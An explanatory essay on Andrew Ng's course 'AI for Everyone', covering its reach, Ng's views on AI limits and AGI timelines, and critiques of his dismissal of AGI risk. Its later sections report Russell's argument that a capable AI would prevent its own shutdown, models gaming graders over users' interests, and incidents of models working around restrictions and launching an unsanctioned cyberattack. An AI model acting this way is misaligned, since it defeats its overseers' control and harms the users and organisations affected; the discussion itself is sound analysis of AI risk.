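# Andrew Ng's "AI for Everyone" and its teaching on AGI, hype and ethics

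## The course, its teacher and its reach

"AI for Everyone" is a non-technical course about artificial intelligence. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, teaches it on Coursera, the online course platform he co-founded. It opened in early 2019 and takes about four weeks. Ng aimed it at people who manage, fund or work alongside AI engineers, and most of it concerns what AI can do for a company. The last week covers AI and society. Ng teaches that today's AI is valuable but narrow, that human-level AI is too distant to worry about, and that bias, misuse and jobs are the issues that matter.

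Other prominent AI researchers disagree with Ng about the risks of more powerful AI. His course, which had about 2.57 million enrolments by July 2026, has presented his side of that dispute to a very large audience of non-specialists. It is much harder to establish how many of them finished the course or came to agree with him.

### Andrew Ng and his businesses

In 2010 Ng, then a professor at Stanford, proposed that Google train neural networks (AI systems loosely inspired by the brain) using vast amounts of data and computing power. According to TIME, he suggested that this could lead to AI as capable as a person at any mental task, an idea that could get someone dismissed as a crank at the time. Google accepted, and Ng became the founding lead of Google Brain, its deep learning team. In 2012 he started Coursera with Daphne Koller, a Stanford colleague. Two years later he joined the Chinese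 technology company Baidu, where he spent three years as chief scientist and led an AI group of 1,300 people.

Since then he has mostly taught AI and built companies around it. In 2017 he founded DeepLearning.AI, the education company that produces "AI for Everyone". Coursera also lists him as founder of LandingAI, which sells software for analysing images; managing general partner of AI Fund, which builds AI start-ups; and a member of Amazon's board.

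Ng has a financial stake in how people see AI. Coursera's *Proxy Statement* (2026), a filing for shareholders, shows that he wholly owns DeepLearning.AI and holds 4.3% of Coursera, whose board he chairs. Under Coursera's *Online Course Hosting & Platform Services Agreement*, in force since October 2020, DeepLearning.AI receives half the revenue from most of its courses on the platform. Coursera paid DeepLearning.AI about $8.7 million in 2025 for its whole catalogue, including this course.

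The ties grew closer in July 2026, when Coursera announced a $100 million investment in LearnVector, Ng's new AI tutoring company. According to Axios' *Coursera investing $100 million in Andrew Ng's new startup* (2026), Coursera gets roughly a third of the company, and a special board committee helped review the deal because Ng was on both sides. In *A new AI company from Andrew Ng*, on LearnVector's website, Ng writes that he believes "the opposite" of the view that AI will replace people.

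Ng is an expert on AI, but he also benefits when people conclude that it is useful, learnable and worth adopting, which is close to what the course teaches. That interest doesn't make his account of AI wrong. It also doesn't push him in the same direction on every question, since alarm about jobs can sell courses too.

### Four terms

The course relies on a small vocabulary. One term is supervised learning, which means training a system on labelled examples so that it maps an input A to an output B. If people have marked thousands of emails as spam or not spam, a system can learn from them to mark new ones. A system can also learn to turn speech into text from recordings and their transcripts.

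Ng uses the term artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) for AI that does one thing, such as a spam filter or a speech recogniser. He uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI that could do any intellectual task a human can. Other definitions of AGI differ in ways that affect any forecast of it. Coursera's explainer on AGI describes a machine that "learns and thinks like a human", which covers how the machine works as well as what it can do, so a system could meet Ng's definition without meeting Coursera's.

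Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces text, images or audio. It does not fit well into either of the older categories, narrow AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), because one chatbot can translate, summarise and write code but cannot do everything a person can.

### The four weeks

Ng announced the course in November 2018. Johnson (2018), in *Coursera Co-Founder Andrew Ng Wants to Bring 'AI to Everyone'*, noted that it would come from Ng's own company, whereas many Coursera courses came from universities, and saw it as in some ways an extension of LandingAI's work with businesses. Ng's pitch in *Announcing "AI for Everyone"* reflected this origin. He wrote that he met chief executives daily and that they most often asked how to align long-term strategy with what AI could currently do. He told non-technical business leaders that they would learn to build an AI strategy, and engineers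 that this was the course to ask their manager, vice-president or chief executive to take.

Open Culture's March 2019 notice, *Artificial Intelligence for Everyone*, described the course as about eight hours of work and free to follow, with a $49 charge for a certificate. The course still requires no technical or business background, according to DeepLearning.AI's page for *AI for Everyone*.

The Coursera page, in a copy from May 2026, gives these lengths for the videos:

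| Week | Title | Videos | Minutes | Share of video time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is AI? | 9 | 71 | 27% |
| 2 | Building AI Projects | 8 | 52 | 20% |
| 3 | Building AI in Your Company | 10 | 90 | 34% |
| 4 | AI and Society | 8 | 50 | 19% |

Week 1 covers terminology, data, and what machine learning can and cannot do. Week 2 follows a machine learning project and a data science project from start to finish and explains how to choose a project. Week 3, the longest and most managerial, has case studies of a smart speaker and a self-driving car, a list of the jobs in an AI team, and two videos on Ng's "AI Transformation Playbook" for companies. Week 4 covers a "realistic view" of AI, discrimination, attacks on AI systems, harmful uses, developing economies and jobs. Every week ends with a graded quiz, for which Coursera allows half an hour.

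"AI and Society", taught in Week 4, is one of four modules but takes up 19% of the video time. DeepLearning.AI has also carried the course on its own site since June 2025, and the listing there, *AI for Everyone* (2025), gives each video's length to the second. Week 4's videos add up to 3,025 seconds out of 15,781. They are all compulsory, but the other three weeks include optional videos on technical subjects. For a learner who skips those, Week 4 is 24% of the viewing.

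The lesson called "A realistic view of AI" lasts seven minutes and 26 seconds, or 2.8% of the total. If it changes what people think about the long-term future of AI, Ng's reputation probably contributes a good deal.

### How many people it reached

Coursera's page for *AI For Everyone* showed 2,565,497 enrolments and 52,470 reviews on 22 July 2026. Nearly 82% of the reviewers gave it five stars, and about one in 180 gave it one or two. The page for its sequel, *Generative AI for Everyone*, which Ng released in 2023, showed 806,196 enrolments and 5,107 reviews in June 2026. Adding the two enrolment figures would overstate the audience, because some people will have taken both courses.

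Many learners arrive through an organisation. Coursera had more than 1,730 paying businesses, governments and campuses at the end of 2025, according to its shareholder filing, and these customers can offer courses to their staff or students. One copy of the page for Coursera's *AI for Everyone* is from the programme of a "tourism academy", and the July 2026 copy is also from an organisation's programme. The public figures do not show how many of the 2.57 million came this way, or how many of the 1,730 customers use this course. The page displays the logos of Petrobras, Tata, Danone and other large firms, but the sequel's page has the same row, so the logos are no evidence that those firms assign Ng's course.

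How people come to the course affects how the numbers should be read. Someone who signs up on their own is probably already curious about AI, while an employee whose manager assigns the course may be less keen and more likely to finish.

### How many finished

Enrolling takes a few clicks, and Coursera doesn't give a completion figure on its course pages. Any estimate has to be based on published completion rates for other open online courses, which vary widely.

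An SMU press release, *Ethics-focused AI literacy course beats national completion rates*, gives the highest estimate of completion rates for large open courses, typically 25% to 67%, and compares this with 75% for a free AI course at the University of North Texas. Research has found much lower rates. Katy Jordan's *Massive Open Online Course Completion Rates Revisited* (2015) found that a median of 12.6% of enrolled students finished, and that shorter courses had higher rates. *The MOOC Pivot* (2019), by Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente, found that only about 3% of participants in Harvard's and MIT's open courses finished in 2017–18, compared with 46% of those on the paid certificate track.

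Applied to 2.57 million enrolments, these completion rates give between about 80,000 and 1.7 million people. Jordan's median gives roughly 320,000. The bottom of the range looks too low for this course, because about two in three finishers would then have had to leave one of its 52,470 reviews (although some reviewers will have stopped early). Ng's course is also short and undemanding, which should raise its completion rate. A few hundred thousand completions is a reasonable but rough guess.

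### What learners came to believe

People can also finish a course without agreeing with it, since a learner can pass a quiz by reproducing the teacher's position while privately thinking it mistaken. The direct test would be to ask people about AGI before and after they took "AI for Everyone", ideally alongside a similar group who did not take it. There appears to be no published study that measured learners' attitudes before and after the course, with or without such a comparison group.

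The nearest substitute is *Educating the Public in Artificial Intelligence*, by Kasinidou, Kleanthous and colleagues, which evaluates a different course for the general public. The Open University of Cyprus ran this free eight-unit course, "AI in Everyday Life", from April to June 2025. It combined short recorded lectures with weekly live sessions, quizzes and assignments. Of the 343 people who registered, 169 completed it. They answered two standard questionnaires, on attitudes to AI and on AI literacy, at the start and end of the course. Both used a scale from 1 to 5.

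Positive attitudes rose from 3.793 to 3.871, a statistically significant but small change of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Negative attitudes went from 2.729 to 2.760, a change that chance could easily explain. Literacy rose more, from 3.782 to 4.060. The gains were in recognising, using and evaluating AI, while the ethics part of the scale barely changed. One negative item did shift, with more people agreeing at the end that organisations use AI unethically. Agreement that future uses of AI made them "shiver with discomfort" also rose slightly, though not significantly.

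The Cypriot course seems to have made people somewhat more enthusiastic about AI and more confident with it, but no less worried. It is uncertain whether Ng's course would do the same. The Cypriot course included live teaching and covered ethics in much more depth, and around 70% of those who finished it held a master's degree. They had chosen to enrol and began with favourable views. The study had no comparison group, and its results leave out everyone who dropped out.

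Two American evaluations also suggest gains in understanding, though their methods were weaker. In the public course behind *We Are AI* (2025), learners rated their own grasp of responsible AI out of 10. The average rose from 4.08 to 6.33 in a summer group where 12 people answered both surveys, and from 4.19 to 5.89 in an autumn group where 18 did. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (Biswas, Fussell and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who took a course at the University of Texas at Austin. Average ratings rose on all ten questions about AI literacy. But participants gave both their "before" and "after" ratings at the end, when they knew what the course had set out to teach them, which may have led them to underestimate what they knew beforehand. One question asked whether they could tell AI science from science fiction, but the answers measure confidence and don't show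 in which category a learner would put AGI.

None of the three evaluations reports a question on when AGI might arrive or whether it would be dangerous.

Learner reviews are weaker evidence of the course's influence. Some reviewers clearly absorbed Ng's framing. On one page of Coursera's *Learner Reviews & Feedback for AI For Everyone by DeepLearning.AI*, a learner writing in January 2021 repeats the "Goldilocks rule", the course's advice to be neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic about AI. Another reports learning that narrow AI is everywhere, and a third had held a "completely reverse perspective" on what AI could do. A learner elsewhere in the Coursera reviews had mostly pictured robots before taking the course. But most of the two dozen reviews on the first page praise the clarity of the teaching or its use at work, and none mentions AGI. Reviewers are also only about 2% of those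 enrolled, and they tend to be satisfied with the course.

Ng's view of AGI also appears outside the course. Coursera, which Ng chairs, has an explainer on AGI whose editors consulted its sources in May 2026. It cites him as a researcher who doubts that human-level AI is close, and gives his estimate as "likely decades away". Readers who never open the course can find the estimate there, but they may not learn his distinction between ANI and AGI. The explainer counts self-driving cars and medical expert systems among examples of AGI "already present" in current systems, though both are ANI in the course's terms.

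## What the course says about AI's limits and AGI

Ng bases his reassurance about AGI on a practical account of what AI can and cannot do. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's favourable early review, *Andrew Ng's AI For Everyone* (2019), credited him with picking out "the small handful of AI mental models" that beginners need. He offers these models mainly to help managers judge a project, then reasons about the distant future in much the same way.

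The original wording appears in a transcript of the Coursera videos that a learner posted on cnblogs, a Chinese blogging site. A second transcript there, titled *AI For Everyone_Week_1*, opens with the same words. Ng has since rewritten the introduction to Week 1 and may have changed other lessons, so the transcript shows what he taught in 2019, not necessarily what he teaches now.

### The one-second rule

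In Week 1 Ng describes chief executives who ask their engineers for things that AI cannot do. He attributes this to the media and academic papers, which report successes and rarely mention failures. To correct these expectations, he offers the rule of thumb that if a person can do something with about a second of thought, supervised learning can probably automate it, now or soon. A person can see where the other cars are on a road, or whether a phone has a scratch, in that time. Writing a 50-page market report takes far longer, and Ng knew of no team that could get AI to do it.

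He then works through pairs of related tasks:

| Setting | What AI could do | What AI could not do | Ng's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer emails | Sort them into refunds, shipping problems and other requests | Write a sympathetic reply of two or three paragraphs | Too complex to learn from the examples a company has |
| Self-driving cars | Locate other cars | Work out what a person's gesture means | Gestures vary enormously, and mistakes are dangerous |
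| Chest X-rays | Diagnose pneumonia from an image | Learn to do so from ten images and a textbook chapter | Too little data, and no clear input A and output B |

Ng gives the most detail on the email example. A system trained on 1,000 emails, each paired with a good reply, may answer every message with "Thank you for your email" or produce gibberish. He doubts that even 100,000 examples would be enough. Sorting emails into three kinds is much simpler, and a few thousand labelled examples would probably do. He therefore advises looking for tasks that involve a simple concept and have plenty of data. He also warns that a system can fail on data unlike the data it was trained on. For example, a system trained on clean X-rays from a good hospital may do badly at another hospital where patients lie at an angle, while a human doctor would probably adapt.

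One of these examples is an exception to the one-second rule. A driver usually understands a construction worker's raised hand in a second or less, yet Ng lists gestures among the things AI could not read. His explanation is sensible, since video of thousands of people waving at cars is hard to collect and an error could kill someone. But a manager who applied only the one-second rule would have approved a project to read gestures.

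Ng's one-second rule gives a lower limit on what AI can do, though his market report example suggests that the upper limit is not far above it. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a research group that tests AI agents, have since measured that upper limit. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), they timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, gave AI models the same tasks, and estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. That length was about two seconds for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in February 2019, and around 50 minutes for the best model of early 2025, having doubled roughly every seven months in between. By late 2026 the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

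The rule fitted the AI of 2019 fairly well, but within a few years it was no guide to the upper limit of what AI could do. The measurements require success only half the time, which isn't good enough for many jobs, and they use software tasks, which are unusually easy to check. Still, an eight-hour task is nearly 30,000 times as long as a one-second one, and no plausible adjustment for reliability would close that gap.

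Ng was probably right that a company's own emails were too few to learn from, but his email example went wrong because chatbot developers found far more text elsewhere. According to a learner's notes from March 2024 on the Coursera sequel, Ng later explained that a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, uses supervised learning on hundreds of billions of words to predict the next word. This is still a mapping from A to B, and it was enough for a chatbot to write a sympathetic email to a customer whose emails it had never seen.

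In the 2019 course, Ng's rule of thumb for what AI could do was based on what a person can do with a second of thought. In the 2023 sequel, he suggests asking what a fresh graduate could do with broad general knowledge but no knowledge of your company, no internet access and no memory of previous conversations. The newer rule has also become dated, because AI agents can now search the web and keep notes as they work.

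### From narrow AI to fear of robots

Ng points out that people use "AI" to mean both artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) and AGI. In 2019 he saw "tons of progress" in ANI and "almost no progress" in AGI. He calls ANI systems one-trick ponies, though the right trick can be extremely valuable. The public hears about speech recognition and self-driving cars and correctly concludes that AI is advancing fast. Because the same word covers AGI, people then assume that AGI must be advancing too. Ng says this mistake produces "irrational fears about evil clever robots".

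Ng also predicts that AGI will take several technological breakthroughs that nobody has made yet, and that it may be decades, hundreds or even thousands of years away. He concludes that there is no need to worry about it unduly.

Ng's diagnosis of the confusion about AI is the stronger part of his argument. A better spam filter is no evidence that a machine will soon do everything a person can, and someone who infers one from the other has been misled by the use of "AI" for both. But the argument depends on progress in narrow AI staying narrow. If the methods behind narrow systems can also produce systems that do many tasks, progress in narrow AI is some evidence of progress towards AGI. Next-word prediction is a problem for Ng's argument because he describes it as supervised learning, the technique he had used to explain ANI.

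Ng's argument that people shouldn't worry unduly about AGI because it is far off is weaker. A forecast of decades to thousands of years allows for AGI within a young learner's lifetime, and how soon anyone should start preparing depends on how long the preparation takes. The word "unduly" makes his conclusion hard to reject but leaves open how much worry is warranted.

### The 2019 text and the revised text

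After ChatGPT appeared, Ng recorded a new introduction to Week 1. Its transcript is on DeepLearning.AI's site for corporate customers, on a page headed *Quick Guide & Tips*. Much of the old script is still there, including a joke about whether a robot could cut Ng's hair. The passage on AGI is different:

| Subject | 2019 text | Revised text |
|---|---|---|
| What AGI could do | Anything a human can do | Any intellectual task a human can do |
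| Recent progress | "Tons" in ANI | "Tons" in ANI and in generative AI |
| Progress towards AGI | "Almost no progress" | "Baby steps, tiny baby steps" |
| Time to AGI | Decades, hundreds or even thousands of years | Decades, maybe even hundreds of years |
| Fear of robots | "Irrational" | "Overblown and unnecessary" |
| Conclusion | No need for undue worry | No need for undue worry |

Ng now describes ChatGPT as "a bit more general purpose" than the one-trick ponies. He says he hopes to see AGI in his lifetime but isn't sure he will. He again refers to baby steps in *AGI Progress Report*, a letter to readers about "what might be a 50- or 100-year journey". In February 2026 he still expected AGI to take decades, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*.

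Two of the changes bring AGI closer. "Any intellectual task" is a lower bar than "anything", because it leaves out physical skill, and Ng no longer says AGI might take thousands of years. But the near end of his range is decades in both versions, and that end matters most to someone deciding whether to worry. That may be why his conclusion stayed the same. It is still odd that he went from seeing almost no progress to seeing some, in a field he had thought might need millennia, without becoming even slightly more concerned.

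Ng doesn't say in either introduction what would change his mind. He comes closer in the sequel, where he warns learners not to confuse general-purpose AI with AGI. According to the learner's notes, he defines AGI as AI that could learn to drive a car after 20 hours of practice, or complete a PhD thesis in five years. These tests are demanding but useful, because people could recognise a system that passed them.

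The date of the revision is uncertain. Ng mentions ChatGPT, so he made it after November 2022. He also names what the transcript records as "Bot", probably Bard, the chatbot that Google opened to the public in March 2023 and renamed Gemini in February 2024. That suggests he recorded the revision in 2023 or early 2024, though he could have kept using the old name after that. The introduction lasted seven minutes in the 2019 transcript, and Coursera listed it at nine in May 2026, so the new version was probably on the platform by then. The first video on what machine learning can and cannot do had gone from seven minutes to six, so Ng may have edited that lesson too.

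### The Goldilocks rule

Ng returns to AGI in Week 4, in "A realistic view of AI". The lesson is about as long as it was in 2019, but the wording may have changed. In the 2019 text, he retells the story of Goldilocks, who wanted her porridge neither too hot nor too cold, and recommends the same attitude to AI.

Ng counts people who fear superintelligence among those who are too optimistic about AI, because they expect too much of the technology. He has no objection to "a few studies" of what the distant future might look like, or to basic research on it, but he opposes spending heavily on defence against "evil killer robots" when the danger is many decades or even centuries away. He says such fears distract people from "the real issues" and make parts of society needlessly afraid of AI.

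Ng's claim is about priorities, and it is more moderate than the talk of killer robots suggests. Someone who thought AGI fairly dangerous could agree that society should not "over allocate" resources to the danger. They would disagree with Ng about how much is too much, and he gives no figure. The talk of killer robots also weakens his case, because it makes it easy to dismiss a worry without looking at the more careful versions of it.

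In the same lesson, Ng says one limit of AI is that many of the best systems are black boxes, which give good answers but can't explain them. His example is a system that diagnoses a collapsed right lung from a chest X-ray. Engineers can produce a heat map of the parts of the image that most influenced the result, and if the map lights up over the right lung, a doctor has more reason to trust the diagnosis. Ng points out that people are not much better at explaining their judgments, since few of us could say exactly how we recognise a coffee mug. In his experience, engineers can often find an explanation that is good enough for a system to go into use. However, a heat map is only a partial explanation, because it shows which parts of the image mattered but reveals much less about why they led to the diagnosis.

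### The argument about an AI winter

The Goldilocks rule also applies to people who expect too little of AI. Ng describes extreme pessimists as people who see that AI cannot do everything and conclude that another AI winter is coming. Interest and funding have collapsed before, after people discovered that AI could not do all they had hoped. Ng replies that AI now creates "tremendous economic value" and has a clear path to creating more in many industries, which he thinks ensures that AI will keep growing for the foreseeable future.

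A blogger named Matt, an instructional designer who had just finished the course, disputes this on EduGeek Journal. He writes that people also saw great value and a clear path to more before the earlier winters, but investors lost faith once companies had tried the technology and found it inadequate. He thinks AI still has the same core limitations. His students avoid ChatGPT because correcting its output takes longer than doing the work themselves, and he knows of advertising agencies that ban AI because their customers distrust it. He describes a race between disillusionment and economic value that the "next year or two" would decide, and he advises readers to prepare for another winter.

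Matt's historical point is good. In the 1980s some companies saved money with expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules, but the market for them still collapsed. Present value does not "ensure" future growth if investors have paid for much more than they are getting. Matt's evidence about his own time is weaker, because we can't infer much about a whole economy from a few classes and agencies.

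He was wrong about the timing. His post is undated, but ChatGPT already existed when he wrote it, and even if he wrote it as late as 2024, the two years he gave have passed. Spending has risen instead of falling. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had data-centre revenue of about $2.9 billion in its financial year to January 2019, just before the course opened. In the year to January 2025 that revenue was about $115 billion, and Nvidia's sales have kept growing since.

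That is enough to tell whether a winter has come, because a winter is by definition a collapse in interest and funding, but not whether Ng's reason was right. Nvidia's sales are spending by its customers, and reflect the value those customers expect from AI, which may be more than they eventually get. Some observers still expect a collapse. Goldbach (2026), in *First thoughts about AI Winter*, predicts an abrupt one by 2029, caused by an economic downturn and the failure of AI suppliers. Goldbach, who has worked in education and training since 2000, is concerned about schools and colleges that have committed to a single supplier. A winter of that kind could come even if the technology kept improving, so Ng's argument does little to rule it out.

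### Extinction

In the sequel, Ng discusses at more length the fear that AI could cause human extinction. According to the learner's brief notes, he says that the arguments for this risk are not concrete, that technology can be safe without perfect control, and that AI will help with other dangers.

Ng begins the video by conceding that AI has done serious harm. Self-driving cars have had fatal crashes, an automated trading program caused a stock market crash in 2010, and software has led to unfair prison sentences. But he says he does not see how AI could end humanity. He had sought out people who took the possibility seriously. Some feared that a malicious person would use AI to create a biological weapon. Others thought that AI might wipe people out inadvertently, much as people have wiped out other species without noticing. He found these accounts too vague to assess. Most of them amounted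 to saying that it *could* happen, which is true of any new technology.

Ng reasonably asks for a mechanism, because a fear that nobody can explain is hard to act on. But his complaint applies less well to the biological weapon than to his other example. The weapon scenario has a culprit, a motive and a method, and governments already take precautions against people who might try to make one.

He adds that he cannot prove superintelligence won't destroy humanity, because that would mean proving a negative. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands certainty, but a critic could instead ask AI developers to show that the chance is very small. Regulators ask the same of the builders of nuclear power stations, who cannot prove that a station will never melt down either.

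Ng's main analogy for AI is the airplane. Pilots still cannot control a plane completely, because wind and turbulence push it around. Early planes killed many people, but engineers learned from the accidents and developed better planes and rules, until most passengers could board without fearing for their lives. Ng believes that AI is becoming safer in the same way. He also notes that humanity has long controlled things more powerful than any one person, such as companies and nation states.

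The aviation analogy works well for the harms Ng lists at the start, because engineers can investigate a car crash and fix the software. But nobody would be left to learn from extinction, so his argument needs smaller accidents to come first and to resemble the large one closely enough to teach people how to prevent it. That may well happen, but we can't tell from the history of aviation. The example of companies and states offers uncertain reassurance too. They are made up of people, who can refuse orders or change sides, and even so some states have escaped control with terrible results.

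Ng's last argument allows for some risk from AI. Humanity also faces climate change, pandemics and, with a much lower probability, an asteroid strike, and he expects AI to be a key part of the response to all of them. He says AI improves humanity's odds of thriving for the next thousand years. That depends on whether AI removes more danger than it adds, and he estimates neither amount. It also depends on the kind of AI. Narrow AI can already help forecast the weather and design vaccines, so a person could accept everything Ng says about its value and still want to approach superintelligence slowly.

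## Disputes over the AGI lesson

Some of Ng's critics think AGI is about as far off as he does but reject the conclusion he draws from that, so it helps to treat when AGI will arrive and whether it would be dangerous as separate questions. Ng also claims that worrying about AGI does harm now, which could be true whatever the answers to those questions.

### When AGI might arrive

Outside experts are closer to Ng on this than to the heads of AI companies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of a panel that included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. The milestone was a commercially available AI system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system had to do this on at least 90% of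 the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Allowing for the 20% chance that they would not, the experts' figures imply a chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, reaching 50% some time between 2050 and 2065.

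The phrase "decades, maybe even hundreds of years" in Ng's revised text fits the middle of that forecast fairly well but leaves out the early part. A learner who hears only "decades" will not know that experts see a one-in-five chance of AGI within 13 years, a chance most people would want to prepare for.

The same panel has supported Ng before, in that Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of its forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. But AI nearly reached one of the panel's forecasts months early. In spring 2026, its median expert predicted that AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed. That is one reason to take the early part of the range seriously.

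Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded and who answers it. PYMNTS mentions another survey, published in October 2025, in which AI experts gave a 50% chance that AI could do *all* tasks better and more cheaply than people by 2047. That milestone is harder to reach than the panel's, but the forecast date is slightly earlier.

Ng's definition of AGI makes his forecast later. In February 2026 he told Fast Company that AGI in his sense, which would include learning to drive a truck, was "many decades away". He complains that companies announce AGI by lowering the bar, and he has a point. Kahn (2026) describes in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* how Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made that claim after an interviewer suggested that AGI might mean AI able to build a company worth $1 billion. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI reportedly defined AGI as technology that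 could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A machine could meet either definition and still be unable to do much of what people do.

In his January 2026 letter *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" to hold AGI to the standard he thinks the public expects. A judge designs several days of work for a test subject, either a computer or a skilled professional, who has internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. The judge might train the subject as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls and give it feedback. The computer passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine only had to pass for a person in a text chat. Ng notes that when the Loebner Prize competition ran that test, programs had to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges.

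Judges in Ng's test do not reveal the task in advance. He thinks this gives the test an advantage over ordinary benchmarks, because developers end up tuning their models to any published questions. He also hopes the test will protect investment in AI, since if every system failed, the result would reduce the hype and make a bubble less likely.

The proposal still needs some work. Ng does not specify how many judges a system must satisfy or how many jobs it must do, and doing well for a week in a call centre would not show that it could do every intellectual task. The test also takes place entirely at a computer, so a system could pass it without being able to drive a truck. But people could run the test now. If the organisers chose occupations at random and repeated the test each year, changes in the share of jobs that AI could do would show how fast it was approaching Ng's standard, long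 before any system met it.

ARC-AGI-3, an existing benchmark, gives some idea of the pace of progress. Kahn describes it as a set of interactive puzzles in which AI must explore unfamiliar settings and work out its goals as it goes. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve all of the puzzles when the test came out in March 2026, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Some of that gain may come from the tuning Ng complains about, but it is still hard to describe the gain as "tiny baby steps".

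Ng is not hostile to building AGI, which he calls "one of the grandest challenges of our time" in his letter *Artificial General Intelligence*, but he expects it to take a long time for technical reasons. In NBC News' *An AI pioneer says the technology is 'limited' and won't replace humans*, he argues that the methods developers use to train today's models are too complex and manual to lead to AGI by themselves. He had told TIME in 2023 that making existing models bigger would not be enough either. He may be right, but much of the manual work is programming, and AI agents already do a good deal of that.

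The date of AGI may matter less for safety than this argument suggests. *Sock puppets* (Forbes Australia, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

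Christiano's warning does not depend on AGI in Ng's sense. An AI system might be good enough at hacking and persuasion to seize control of important institutions without being able to drive a truck. Defining AGI more strictly makes its predicted date later without changing when such a system could arrive. "High risk" is also too vague to score as a forecast, since three years without a takeover would be evidence against it but would not refute it. We would learn more from testing AI systems for the specific abilities a takeover requires than from either man's date.

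### Whether the danger needs an evil robot

Ng tends to describe the fear he rejects as a fear of evil or conscious machines. In *Andrew Ng*, a Stanford article based on a talk, he says there is "no clear path" to sentient AI and that it might take hundreds or thousands of years. In the Salesforce podcast *The Next Big Questions in AI Research with Andrew Ng*, he goes straight from extinction risk to sentient AI, as if one depended on the other.

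Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that people should worry about superintelligent AI in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and in an article based on it, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. Engineers usually build an AI system to pursue a fixed objective. People cannot write down everything they care about, so the objective will leave something out. When the system is weak, they notice the damage and correct it. A system far more capable than they are would anticipate the correction and prevent it. For example, even if it had no hatred of anyone and no feelings about its own survival, it would stop people from switching it off, because it could not achieve its objective if it were off.

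Russell also does not expect greater intelligence to bring better goals. He points out that making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17. He cites social media algorithms as a small existing example. Engineers designed them to maximise clicks, and they learned to do so by manipulating people's preferences.

In his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (December 2023), Ng considers a scenario without malice, in which someone asks an AI system to reduce carbon emissions and it decides to wipe out humanity. He replies that advanced systems already know that people want them to obey the law and do no harm.

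Russell had answered a similar objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. A machine may understand that it is causing problems for people, Russell wrote, and carry on because its objective gives those problems no weight. Ng's reply shows that a system can know what people want, but it doesn't address Russell's concern about whether the system will act on that knowledge. But the technology has changed since Russell wrote. Developers now train language models on an enormous range of human writing and then on human judgments, so these models do not neatly fit his picture of a machine with one fixed objective, and researchers have to find out what they have learned to pursue.

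In an experiment reported in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided with the grader more often. Nobody had tried to build a model that pleased its grader at the user's expense, so this is a modest example of the kind of error Russell describes.

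Cases have also occurred outside experiments. Fortune (2026) reported that models under internal testing at Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) found that in most of the cases it covered, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

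These reports show that a capable system can act against its developers' wishes without being evil, so Ng's dismissal of evil robots does not rule out the danger. They do not show that AI is likely to cause human extinction. The models in the experiment had a preference about whom to please, and the researchers had deliberately left out safety training. In the incidents, models appear to have overstepped while trying to finish a task. Nothing in the reports suggests that the models planned to harm humanity or had the means to do so.

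His Senate statement contains a more careful argument, an estimate of the chance that AI will take over and cause extinction in the next 100 years. He breaks the scenario into three steps and multiplies their probabilities:

| Step | Ng's estimate |
|---|---|
| A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity | Less than 1 in 1,000 |
| Other leading AI systems fail to spot it and stop it | Less than 1 in 100 |
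| It gains the ability to kill everyone | Less than 1 in 100 |
| All three | 1 in 10 million |

Ng says that the calculation is hypothetical and that some of its assumptions are debatable. The most debatable is that each step stays unlikely after the one before it has happened. If developers train the other leading systems by similar methods, those systems may share the flaw and fail to raise the alarm. A rogue system clever enough to evade them is also more likely to get hold of a weapon. If each of the last two steps has even odds once the one before it has happened, the answer becomes 1 in 4,000, with Ng's estimate of the first step unchanged. Those odds are as invented as his, but the result shows how much the answer depends on this assumption.

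Ng's estimate of the risk is far lower than those of other researchers. Fortune cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome. That is half a million times Ng's figure, though it covers a broader range of disasters. Ng thinks people overestimate the chance of unlikely catastrophes because they can picture them vividly, and he objects to averaging opinions. Both are fair warnings about surveys, but they also apply to his own three estimates, for which he gives brief reasons but no data. He proposes that government agencies work through such scenarios in detail, which is a good way to narrow the gap, especially if they estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened.

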